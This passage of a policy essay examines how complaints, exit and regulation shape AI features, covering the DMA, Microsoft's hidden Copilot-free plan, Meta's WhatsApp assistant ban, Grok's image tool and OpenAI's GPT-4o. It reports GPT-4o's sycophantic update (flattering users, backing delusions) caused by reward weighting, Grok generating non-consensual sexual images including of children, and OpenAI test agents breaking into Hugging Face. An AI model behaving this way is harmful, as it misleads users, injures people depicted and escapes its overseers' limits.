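| 7 | Let other messaging services exchange messages with its own | Leave without losing contacts |

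All of these duties make it easier to leave at least part of a product. None requires a company to answer complaints, though by Hirschman's reasoning a company is likely to take complaints more seriously when users can leave. Disclosure duties, which mostly come from consumer law, help users both leave and complain, because users can't choose an option they have never heard of or complain that a company has hidden it.

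The Act doesn't fit AI features well. Article 6(3) lets people remove apps, but an AI summary above search results or a writing button in Notepad isn't an app. Article 5(8) applies only to bundles of two listed services, and chatbots aren't on the list. Virtual assistants are, but the Commission hasn't designated any. Lawmakers considered a general ban on tying products together but left it out.

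The list also omits some products, such as Microsoft's browser Edge. In September 2026, the EU's General Court upheld the Commission's decision not to designate it (Thurrott, 2026, *EU General Court Confirms That Microsoft Edge is Not a Gatekeeper*), so the duties for listed browsers don't apply to Edge's Copilot features. Europeans can still uninstall Edge because Windows is on the list, and PC Gamer's *A glorious day* quotes Microsoft's promise that its other apps won't then prompt them to reinstall it.

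In AI, the Act has mostly helped people replace one assistant with another. Microsoft now lets users set the Copilot key on newer keyboards to open a rival's assistant. In January 2026 the Commission began to specify how Google must give other AI companies the same access to Android features that its own assistant, Gemini, has. These changes help someone who prefers ChatGPT to Copilot but do little for someone who wants no assistant at all.

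### The cheaper plan without Copilot

In October 2025, Australia's consumer regulator, the ACCC, sued Microsoft over how it added Copilot to household Microsoft 365 subscriptions. The yearly price of the Personal plan rose from A$109 to A$159 and that of the Family plan from A$139 to A$179, according to Capital Brief's *ACCC takes Microsoft to court for misleading 2.7m Microsoft 365 subscribers*. The ACCC alleges in *Microsoft in court for allegedly misleading millions of Australians* that Microsoft told about 2.7 million subscribers to accept Copilot at the higher price or cancel. A third option, a "Classic" plan without Copilot at the old price, appeared only after subscribers had started to cancel.

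By the earlier calculation, a company gains most from an off switch by showing it only to people about to leave. Microsoft's Classic plan fits that description almost exactly. Verdict reported that the regulator's chair, Gina Cass-Gottlieb, alleges Microsoft deliberately hid the plan to keep more people on the expensive ones.

Subscribers found the plan before the ACCC acted. They criticised the price rise and told each other to start cancelling so that the offer would appear, according to Information Age's *Microsoft 365 price hikes misled Australians, ACCC says*. The ACCC then used consumers' reports and comments in forums such as Reddit, and credited consumers with alerting it to the problem.

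Complaints can therefore work through a regulator even when the company has little reason to fear losing the complainers. Cass-Gottlieb said that the office programs had few substitutes and that many people wouldn't cancel lightly. Under Hirschman's account of monopoly, Microsoft could discount complaints from such people. But a regulator has to decide whether the company broke the law, not how many customers will leave, so a clear screenshot of a misleading email may be more useful to it than thousands of angry posts.

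A penalty also reduces what a company can expect to gain by hiding an option. JURIST's *Australia Competition and Consumer Commission sues Microsoft for misleading consumers* (2025) lists a maximum of A$50 million or three times the benefit among the possible penalties. Suppose a third of the 2.7 million subscribers would have chosen a Classic plan and each overpaid by A$40 in a year. Microsoft would have gained A$36 million, and a penalty of three times that would be A$108 million. Microsoft would then expect to profit from hiding the plan only if it thought the chance of such a penalty was less than one in three.

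Microsoft said it was reviewing the claim. In November 2025 it apologised to its Australian subscribers and offered refunds to those who moved to a Classic plan by the end of the year. The court does not seem to have ruled yet on whether Microsoft broke the law.

A subscriber can still check for the Classic plan by starting to cancel. Windows Latest's reporter found it this way in the United States in June 2026, though Microsoft doesn't offer it to everyone or in every region. A rule against misleading people can make a company disclose a plan without Copilot, but not keep selling it. The ACCC has warned that Microsoft controls its plans and prices and could change them at any time.

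### Rival assistants in WhatsApp

Until January 2026, people could use ChatGPT, Perplexity and smaller assistants inside WhatsApp (The Brussels Times, *EU accuses Meta of stifling competition*). In October 2025, Meta announced terms that would ban these assistants, and from 15 January 2026 only Meta AI was left.

Italy's competition authority had already opened a case in July 2025 because Meta had put its assistant into WhatsApp without users asking for it. The authority later expanded the case to cover Meta's ban on rivals, and in December it ordered Meta to suspend the ban in Italy. The Commission opened its own investigation that month. It has since absorbed the Italian case on the same topic, according to European Interest's *European Commission keeps measures over Meta’s antitrust breach*.

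In February 2026, the European Commission sent Meta formal charges, which it announced in *Commission notifies Meta of possible interim measures* (2026). In March, Meta let its rivals back onto WhatsApp for a fee. The Commission decided that the fee had the same effect as a ban, and on 9 June it ordered Meta to restore free access within five working days. *Commission imposes interim measures on Meta to preserve free access to WhatsApp* (2026) explains that Meta appears to have abused a dominant position, and that waiting for a final decision could do lasting damage to a fast-growing market. Meta could be fined up to 10% of its yearly turnover if it does not comply.

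Meta said it would appeal. It called the order "regulatory overreach" that would let OpenAI and other large companies use for free a product that many European businesses pay for (Chan, 2026, *EU orders Meta to restore WhatsApp access for rival AI chatbots*). Meta has a fair point that large companies benefit, but so do the small assistants it shut out. The Commission's full decision, published in October, rejected Meta's arguments that rivals didn't need WhatsApp, that technical pressures justified the ban and that the fee had restored meaningful access (MLex, *Meta’s interim order over AI assistants published by EU Commission*). The order lasts until the investigation ends, or until June 2029 at the latest.

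People in the EEA can therefore use a rival assistant in WhatsApp again, if its maker offers it there. They can stop using Meta AI without leaving their contacts, which makes switching much easier. But the order doesn't require Meta to remove its own assistant or add an off switch, so it doesn't resolve the first Italian complaint, that users had received an assistant they never asked for.

Article 7 of the DMA could eventually make it easier for users to leave WhatsApp over Meta AI. Two new messaging services, BirdyChat and Haiket, have been able to exchange messages with WhatsApp since November 2025, so someone who switched to one of them could still write to friends who stayed. Only these two small services have connected so far, and Meta doesn't have to support voice and video calls with them until September 2027.

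### Google's contracts for Gemini

The remedies in the US search case against Google limit its agreements with phone and browser makers. Judge Amit Mehta found in 2024 that Google was an illegal monopolist in search, and he decided on the remedies in September 2025. He barred Google from exclusive contracts to distribute its search engine, Chrome, Google Assistant or the Gemini app. Google also cannot withhold its app store from a phone maker that declines to install Gemini, and it must share some search data with qualified competitors, which can include AI companies.

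Google may still pay to be the default, but those contracts can last no more than a year. Judge Mehta rejected the government's requests to make Google sell Chrome and show users a choice screen. Google appealed in January 2026, and the government in February.

The remedy doesn't give users any new controls. A phone maker can now install a rival assistant alongside Gemini or instead of it, but users benefit only if the phone maker chooses to do so. Google can also keep paying the phone maker, whose interests may differ from the buyer's. The remedy may lead to more competition between assistants in a few years, but it does little for users who want to remove Gemini now.

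### How many people use these rights

The Commission's review provides some numbers. They vary a good deal with what people have to do.

| What people could do | What happened | Whose figure |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse to let a gatekeeper combine their data | More than 45% refused at some gatekeepers, and up to 90% in some cases | The Commission's monitoring |
| Pick a browser from a list | Aloha had 250% more new users, and Firefox's daily users on iPhones doubled in Germany and France | The browser makers |
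| Install a different app store on an iPhone | The share who gave up partway fell from 65% to 25% after Apple simplified the steps | One developer |
| Move their data to another service | "Thousands" of people did so, across all gatekeepers | The Commission |

The browser makers' percentage gains are large partly because their browsers had few users to begin with. Similarly, in the search experiment described earlier, asking Google users to choose a search engine raised Bing's share by about 170%, even though Google kept nearly all of those users. The browser makers also had an interest in reporting good news, and their figures don't show how many of the new users stayed.

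The consent figures matter more for AI features, even though they concern data rather than assistants. Refusing to share data takes one click and lets people keep using a service they already know, while choosing a browser means comparing products they may never have tried. If people responded similarly to AI features, asking "Do you want this assistant?" could lead far more of them to refuse than a list of rival assistants would. But the Commission didn't name the companies with the highest refusal rates, and people may care more about their data than about AI features.

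How companies present the choice also matters. The Commission found that Meta broke Article 5(2) by making people consent or pay for a subscription. Since January 2026, Meta has offered a free version with less personalised adverts. In 2024, the Commission investigated whether the design of Apple's browser list discouraged people from choosing freely. It closed the case in 2025 after Apple made changes.

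The app-store figure suggests that a difficult installation process can stop many people who have already decided to get at least some apps outside Apple's store. Out of every 100 people who set out to install the rival store, 35 finished under the old design and 75 under the new one. An off switch that takes several menus to reach may stop a similar share of the people who look for it.

Few people have moved their data so far. Even if "thousands" meant almost 10,000 people, all using one service with the minimum 45 million users, that would be only about one user in 4,500. Many people may not know they have this right, and those who do need another service worth moving to. Around 40 outside companies had connected to the gatekeepers' transfer systems by the time of the review.

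Slow compliance is another reason the effects are small. In *Belated, reluctant, and partial*, the Browser Choice Alliance complains that Microsoft announced some of its changes to Windows more than a year after they were due. The alliance represents Microsoft's competitors, but the dates support its complaint. The duties began in March 2024, and Microsoft announced the changes in June 2025. Wolters Kluwer's *Gatekeepers Submit their DMA Compliance Reports* found that Microsoft, Meta and Amazon had since changed very little in how they comply.

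### What the companies object to

Companies warn that such rules delay new products. Google brought AI summaries in search results to the EU in March 2025, ten months after the United States. Apple kept its AI features, Apple Intelligence, off European iPhones in 2024 and blamed the DMA. The features arrived the following spring. These delays did happen, but a company that wants weaker rules has a reason to blame the law for them. Whether a delay is bad also depends on the user. Europeans who wanted Apple Intelligence waited about five months longer than iPhone users in the United States, but anyone who dislikes AI summaries had ten more months without them.

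The security objection is harder to dismiss for AI. Gatekeepers told the Commission that opening their systems to rivals is expensive and can put people's privacy and security at risk. An assistant that reads messages, sees the screen and acts in other apps needs deep access, and researchers had shown with Recall how attackers could misuse a record of what appears on the screen. Each additional company with such access gives attackers another target. But the gatekeeper's own assistant creates the same kind of risk, so the argument supports strict rules for every assistant better than it supports an exception for Gemini or Copilot. The Commission expects some gatekeepers to use "fallacious privacy and security arguments" to avoid complying, and plans guidelines to prevent this.

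Rules against favouring a company's own services can also make a product less convenient. To comply with the DMA, Google removed some links to its own Maps and Flights services from its search results, so people who liked those links now need an extra step. Some businesses also lost space on the results page to travel and shopping comparison sites. Trade associations told the Commission that small hotels and similar businesses had lost 20–30% of their web traffic or direct sales. The associations want the rules changed, however, and AI summaries may explain part of the loss, because they also reduce clicks and reached Google's European results during the same period.

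## Who complains, and whether their demands make AI safer

Complaints and laws can both give people more control over AI features, but more control doesn't necessarily mean more safety. That depends on whether the people who complain want what other users want, whether users want what is good for everyone else a feature affects, and whether users can see the danger.

### Loud objectors and quiet users

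In January 2026 the search engine DuckDuckGo asked the public to vote "Yes AI" or "No AI". Of about 175,000 votes, 90% were against AI, according to TweakTown's *'AI should be a choice. Here's where you stand'*.

The voters were far from a random sample. Anyone on the web could vote, and DuckDuckGo didn't track voters, so it couldn't separate its own users from everyone else, according to TechSpot. The company first hid a link to the vote on its No AI search page, where somebody found it and shared it on the social network Bluesky. Two employees recalled in DuckDuckGo's *Duck Tales* that almost 50,000 votes arrived before the company promoted the vote.

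If half of all users dislike AI in search, a 90% "no" vote requires objectors to be nine times as likely to vote as everyone else. If only one user in five dislikes it, objectors would have to be 36 times as likely to vote. Ratios like these would be surprising in an ordinary survey, but less so in a vote that began on a page for people avoiding AI.

DuckDuckGo's head of communications, Kamyl Bazbaz, said in the same conversation that the company's own surveys showed good feedback on its AI answers. Other developers likewise tell critics that many people use the features quietly. That's reasonable, because contented users seldom write in. But outsiders can't check unpublished surveys, and turning features on by default inflates usage figures.

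Users who don't complain aren't necessarily happy with AI. In a national poll of US adults by Quinnipiac University (2026), 51% had used AI to research topics they were curious about, but respondents overall were more concerned than excited about AI. A person can use a chatbot every day and still worry about what it will do to their job.

Actions that take some effort are better evidence than a vote. After Google announced more AI in its search engine in May 2026, traffic to DuckDuckGo's No AI page tripled and installations of its iPhone browser rose by 33%, according to Tom's Guide's *Traffic triples to DuckDuckGo ‘No AI’ Search*. These are DuckDuckGo's own figures, and traffic that triples from a small base is still small, but they show that some people acted on their dislike.

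Whether complainers are typical may not matter much for safety. One report is enough if it shows that malware can copy everything Recall has stored, whereas a developer who hears that an assistant is annoying needs to know how many other users agree.

### The update that test users liked

OpenAI's GPT-4o was ChatGPT's default model from May 2024 to August 2025. Users helped get one version withdrawn for being unsafe, and later fought to keep the model when OpenAI wanted to replace it.

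On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o more sycophantic, or prone to telling people what they wanted to hear. VentureBeat (2025) reported that it praised almost any idea and sometimes supported delusions. OpenAI later admitted that the model had also fuelled anger and urged people to act on impulse.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how this probably happened. During training, the model writes answers, OpenAI scores them on several measures, and the training process makes high-scoring answers more likely. The April update added a score based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the influence of the main score, which had been limiting sycophancy.

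Suppose, using invented numbers, that an honest answer gets 8 points on the main score and 5 from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, while a flattering answer gets 6 and 9. The honest answer wins as long as user ratings make up less than a third of the total weight. Above that, the training process favours flattery. A fairly small change in the weights could therefore have a large effect on how the model behaves.

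OpenAI's checks before release didn't stop the update. The company had no test for sycophancy, and the results of its other tests looked good. Users in a small trial seemed to like the new version. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI trusted the users' reaction and released the update without announcing it.

Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, told Fortune (2025) that the behaviour contradicted the company's published rules for its models. OpenAI watched early use and read users' feedback, and by Sunday 27 April it had changed the model's instructions to limit the damage. It began restoring the previous version the next day.

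User pressure made AI safer within days in this case. The update had passed OpenAI's own tests, so it would probably have stayed in place longer without the complaints. But users had also helped to cause the problem by giving flattering answers a thumbs-up. Someone rating a single answer sees only praise for their own idea, which they may think it deserves, while people comparing answers online could see that ChatGPT was praising nearly everybody.

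### The campaign to keep GPT-4o

OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 7 August 2025, when it launched GPT-5. Techzine's *OpenAI to kill off GPT-4o, along with other legacy models* reports that users protested under #keep4o and that the company reversed its decision within 24 hours. Paying users could then choose the old model again. They got a version from before or after the sycophantic update, rather than the update itself.

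*Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) studied 1,482 English posts from the first nine days. About 27% expressed an emotional attachment to the model, and 13% described depending on it for work or other tasks. Some people called it a friend or said it had helped them through depression. A creative professional said that losing it without notice had badly hurt their business.

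Many also objected to having no say. Of the 31 posts that described the change as forced or imposed, 16 (52%) made demands about users' rights, compared with about 15% of the other posts. Lai treats this result as suggestive because 31 posts is a small sample.

*The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026), a larger study, covers 61,846 posts from August 2025 to March 2026. Wu used GPT-4o mini, another OpenAI model, to sort them by subject. Among posts that gave a reason for keeping GPT-4o, 37% mentioned trust or a continuing relationship and 28% said nothing could replace it. Only 2.3% of the posts Wu could classify were mainly about alternatives.

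ChatGPT as a whole is easy to replace, but these users saw GPT-4o as a particular companion that no other service could provide. One wrote of a chatbot persona, "Without the 4o, he's not Rui." Lai argues that they could only protest, because switching to a rival would not have brought the companion back.

Their demand conflicted with OpenAI's view of what was safe. As Wu notes, the company had listed less "unhealthy" emotional reliance among GPT-5's improvements over GPT-4o. In September 2025 it confirmed that ChatGPT could switch away from the user's chosen model when a conversation became sensitive or emotional. OpenAI described this as a safety measure, but many in the #keep4o campaign saw such changes as interference with the model they had asked for.

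Users' attachment to the model may itself be one of the model's risks. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) cites a researcher's warning that a model built to respond to people's emotions can lead them to oppose its retirement. If so, the loudest protests may be about the models that people rely on too much. But a company could use this argument to dismiss any satisfied customer, and it doesn't apply to people who needed GPT-4o for their work or wanted more notice. The comments collected in *The GPT-4o Shock* (2025) include expressions of grief in Japanese and English, but also a complaint that the new model was worse at reasoning.

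On 29 January 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February. Only 0.1% of users still chose it each day, and the company said it had used the earlier feedback to make its newer models warmer and offer a choice of tones. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported that users were revolting again, partly because they found the new model cold. Posts using #keep4o peaked around the retirement date, but this time OpenAI didn't reverse its decision.

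The 0.1% figure understates GPT-4o's share among people who could choose it, because most ChatGPT users didn't pay and so didn't have the choice. If one user in twenty paid, which is only a guess, about 2% of those with the choice used it each day. Still, only a small part of these daily users posted in protest. If the 0.1% refers to ChatGPT's 900 million weekly users at the time, about 900,000 people used GPT-4o each day, whereas Wu counted 6,270 accounts posting over eight months, with an average of nearly ten posts each.

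Some of what the protesters wanted was compatible with safety. Removing a model overnight could harm people who relied on it for emotional support, whether or not that reliance was healthy. Lai suggests archives, optional access to old models, or ways to carry parts of a relationship over to a new model. OpenAI's two weeks' notice in 2026 was a small step in that direction. Keeping the model permanently is harder to defend if it encouraged more unhealthy reliance than its successors.

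Users can also push for looser safeguards. In its retirement announcement, OpenAI said that users wanted fewer unnecessary refusals and less "preachy" answers, and that it was working on a version of ChatGPT for adults. Removing pointless refusals would improve the product without making it less safe, but a user whose request the chatbot has just refused isn't well placed to judge which refusals are pointless.

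### When the person harmed isn't the user

Most of GPT-4o's risks fell on its users, but the risks of the image tool that Elon Musk's company xAI added to the social network X at the end of 2025 fell on other people. *Musk's Grok created three million sexualised images, research says* (The Star, 2026) describes how users could ask xAI's chatbot, Grok, to alter a photo of a real person with a request such as "remove her clothes".

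The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a British non-profit, examined a random sample of 20,000 of the 4.6 million images Grok made over 11 days. About 65% were sexualised, which implies roughly 3 million sexualised images, including 23,000 of children, according to Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images*. The figure for children is based on only about 100 images in the sample, so chance alone could have made it a fifth too high or too low. CCDH also used AI to help classify the images, which adds some error, though even a much lower figure would be appalling.

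Grok's image feature was in high demand, with requests reaching 199,612 on 2 January alone, according to an analysis quoted in Briefly's *Grok AI generated about 3m sexualised images this month, research says*. The people making these requests got what they wanted and had no reason to complain. Privacy International's *Collateral Damage* points out that the victims included women whose ordinary photos other people had taken from the internet. Never joining X, or leaving it in protest, did not make a woman safer, because anyone could upload a picture of her.

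Meta's Muse Image had also put the risk on the people in the photos. Kovid Goyal argued that calibre's critics may not choose for others. That argument also counts against Grok, because a user who has it undress a stranger in a photo is choosing for that stranger.

The earlier calculation of the critical exit share leaves out such harm because it counts only the company's own gains and losses. Suppose again that a company makes $20 a year on each user and a feature adds $2, but the feature does $3 worth of harm to other people per user. Society would be better off without the feature, yet the company profits from it unless at least about 9% of users leave. If courts or regulators make the company pay for a third of the harm, the feature adds only $1 and the critical exit share falls to just under 5%, which makes user pressure more effective. If the company has to pay for all the harm, it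 should withdraw the feature even if nobody leaves.

Governments reacted to Grok within days. On 6 January, Fortune (2026) quoted a European Commission spokesman: "This is not spicy. This is illegal." Britain's communications regulator, Ofcom, opened an investigation on 12 January, and X restricted the feature two days later. Indonesia, Malaysia and the Philippines banned Grok. The Journal reported that the Philippines ended its ban after xAI agreed to change the tool for the local market.

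The Philippine ban is the clearest evidence that government pressure worked, because xAI offered that government a specific change. X's restriction followed both public outrage and official threats, so the dates don't show which one prompted it. The restriction was also incomplete. The separate Grok app reportedly continued to digitally undress people, and IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) described explicit content still on the platform in June.

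The formal investigations have been slow. Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026) shows that by October the regulator had dropped part of its case, after X fixed a fault that let unverified accounts see pornography. Ofcom was still gathering evidence about illegal images and had made no finding. It can fine X up to 10% of the company's worldwide revenue.

The European Commission is also still investigating X under the Digital Services Act, which requires the largest platforms to assess and reduce the risks of their services. In *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, Vergnolle (2026) found that none of X's three annual risk reports had assessed Grok, and that one had rated the spread of child abuse images a "low risk item". Grok's safety team reportedly had two or three people for most of 2025. Vergnolle thinks Europe probably needs to enforce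 its existing rules more than it needs new ones.

The EU passed a new rule anyway, which lawmakers agreed on in May 2026 after the outrage over Grok, according to Brussels Signal's *EU bans AI ‘nudifier’ apps and delays wider AI Act rules* (2026). The European Parliament's *AI Act* explains that the rule bans AI systems that make child abuse material or sexual images of identifiable people without their consent. Companies can still sell general image generators that have adequate safeguards against such use. The ban took effect on 2 December, as the European Commission announced in *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026).

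### Risks that users never see

The victims of Grok's images could find out what the tool did, but people outside a company normally can't see how it trains a model, tests it or uses it internally before release.

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking skills broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. ChatGPT's users had no button or setting to complain about, and turning off every optional feature in the app would not have affected the test.

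Users can still leave when they learn of such an incident, as some left ChatGPT over OpenAI's military contract. But they depend on somebody to tell them, and a company that reports its accidents honestly may lose more customers than one that hides them. User pressure could therefore discourage disclosure unless the law requires it or outside evaluators have enough access to discover accidents themselves.

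Some dangers stay hidden after release too. OpenAI checks whether its most capable models could help someone carry out a cyberattack or make a biological weapon. People who use ChatGPT for recipes would never notice that ability, and anyone who wanted to misuse it wouldn't report it. When a model is open, people who can modify it can also remove its safeguards.

### Complaints alongside evaluators and the law

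Even so, user pressure is a fast check on careless deployment, and it doesn't depend on a regulator having foreseen the problem. OpenAI had no test for sycophancy and X's risk reports didn't cover Grok, but the public noticed both problems within days. Hundreds of millions of people will try things that no test team has thought of. OpenAI concluded that real-world use helps it spot subtle problems, such as changes in tone, that its tests miss.

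Complaints also prompt regulators to act. Ofcom opened its case after widespread reports about Grok, much as Australia's regulator had used forum posts about Microsoft's hidden plan. Without complaints from users, even excellent AI laws would probably be enforced badly.

Complaints about a released product come after people have used it. That delay may be acceptable when a chatbot is flattering and the company can restore the old version in a day, but not when a tool produces sexual images of children, because withdrawing the tool doesn't remove the copies people have saved. The more lasting the harm, the stronger the case for outside testing of a feature before release. Outside testers can also examine training and internal use, which users can't see, although even good testers will miss problems that become obvious only when millions of people use a product.

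User pressure is least effective against apps made specifically to undress people. Their customers want what the apps do, so they have little reason to complain or leave, and the operators have little reputation to protect. Only an enforced law can put much pressure on the operators. The day after the EU ban took effect, nine of the ten most popular nudification sites were still available there, according to NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026). One day is too soon to judge the ban. Authorities may need powers like those in Britain's online safety law, under which Ofcom can ask a court to order payment companies and advertisers to drop a service, or internet providers to block it.
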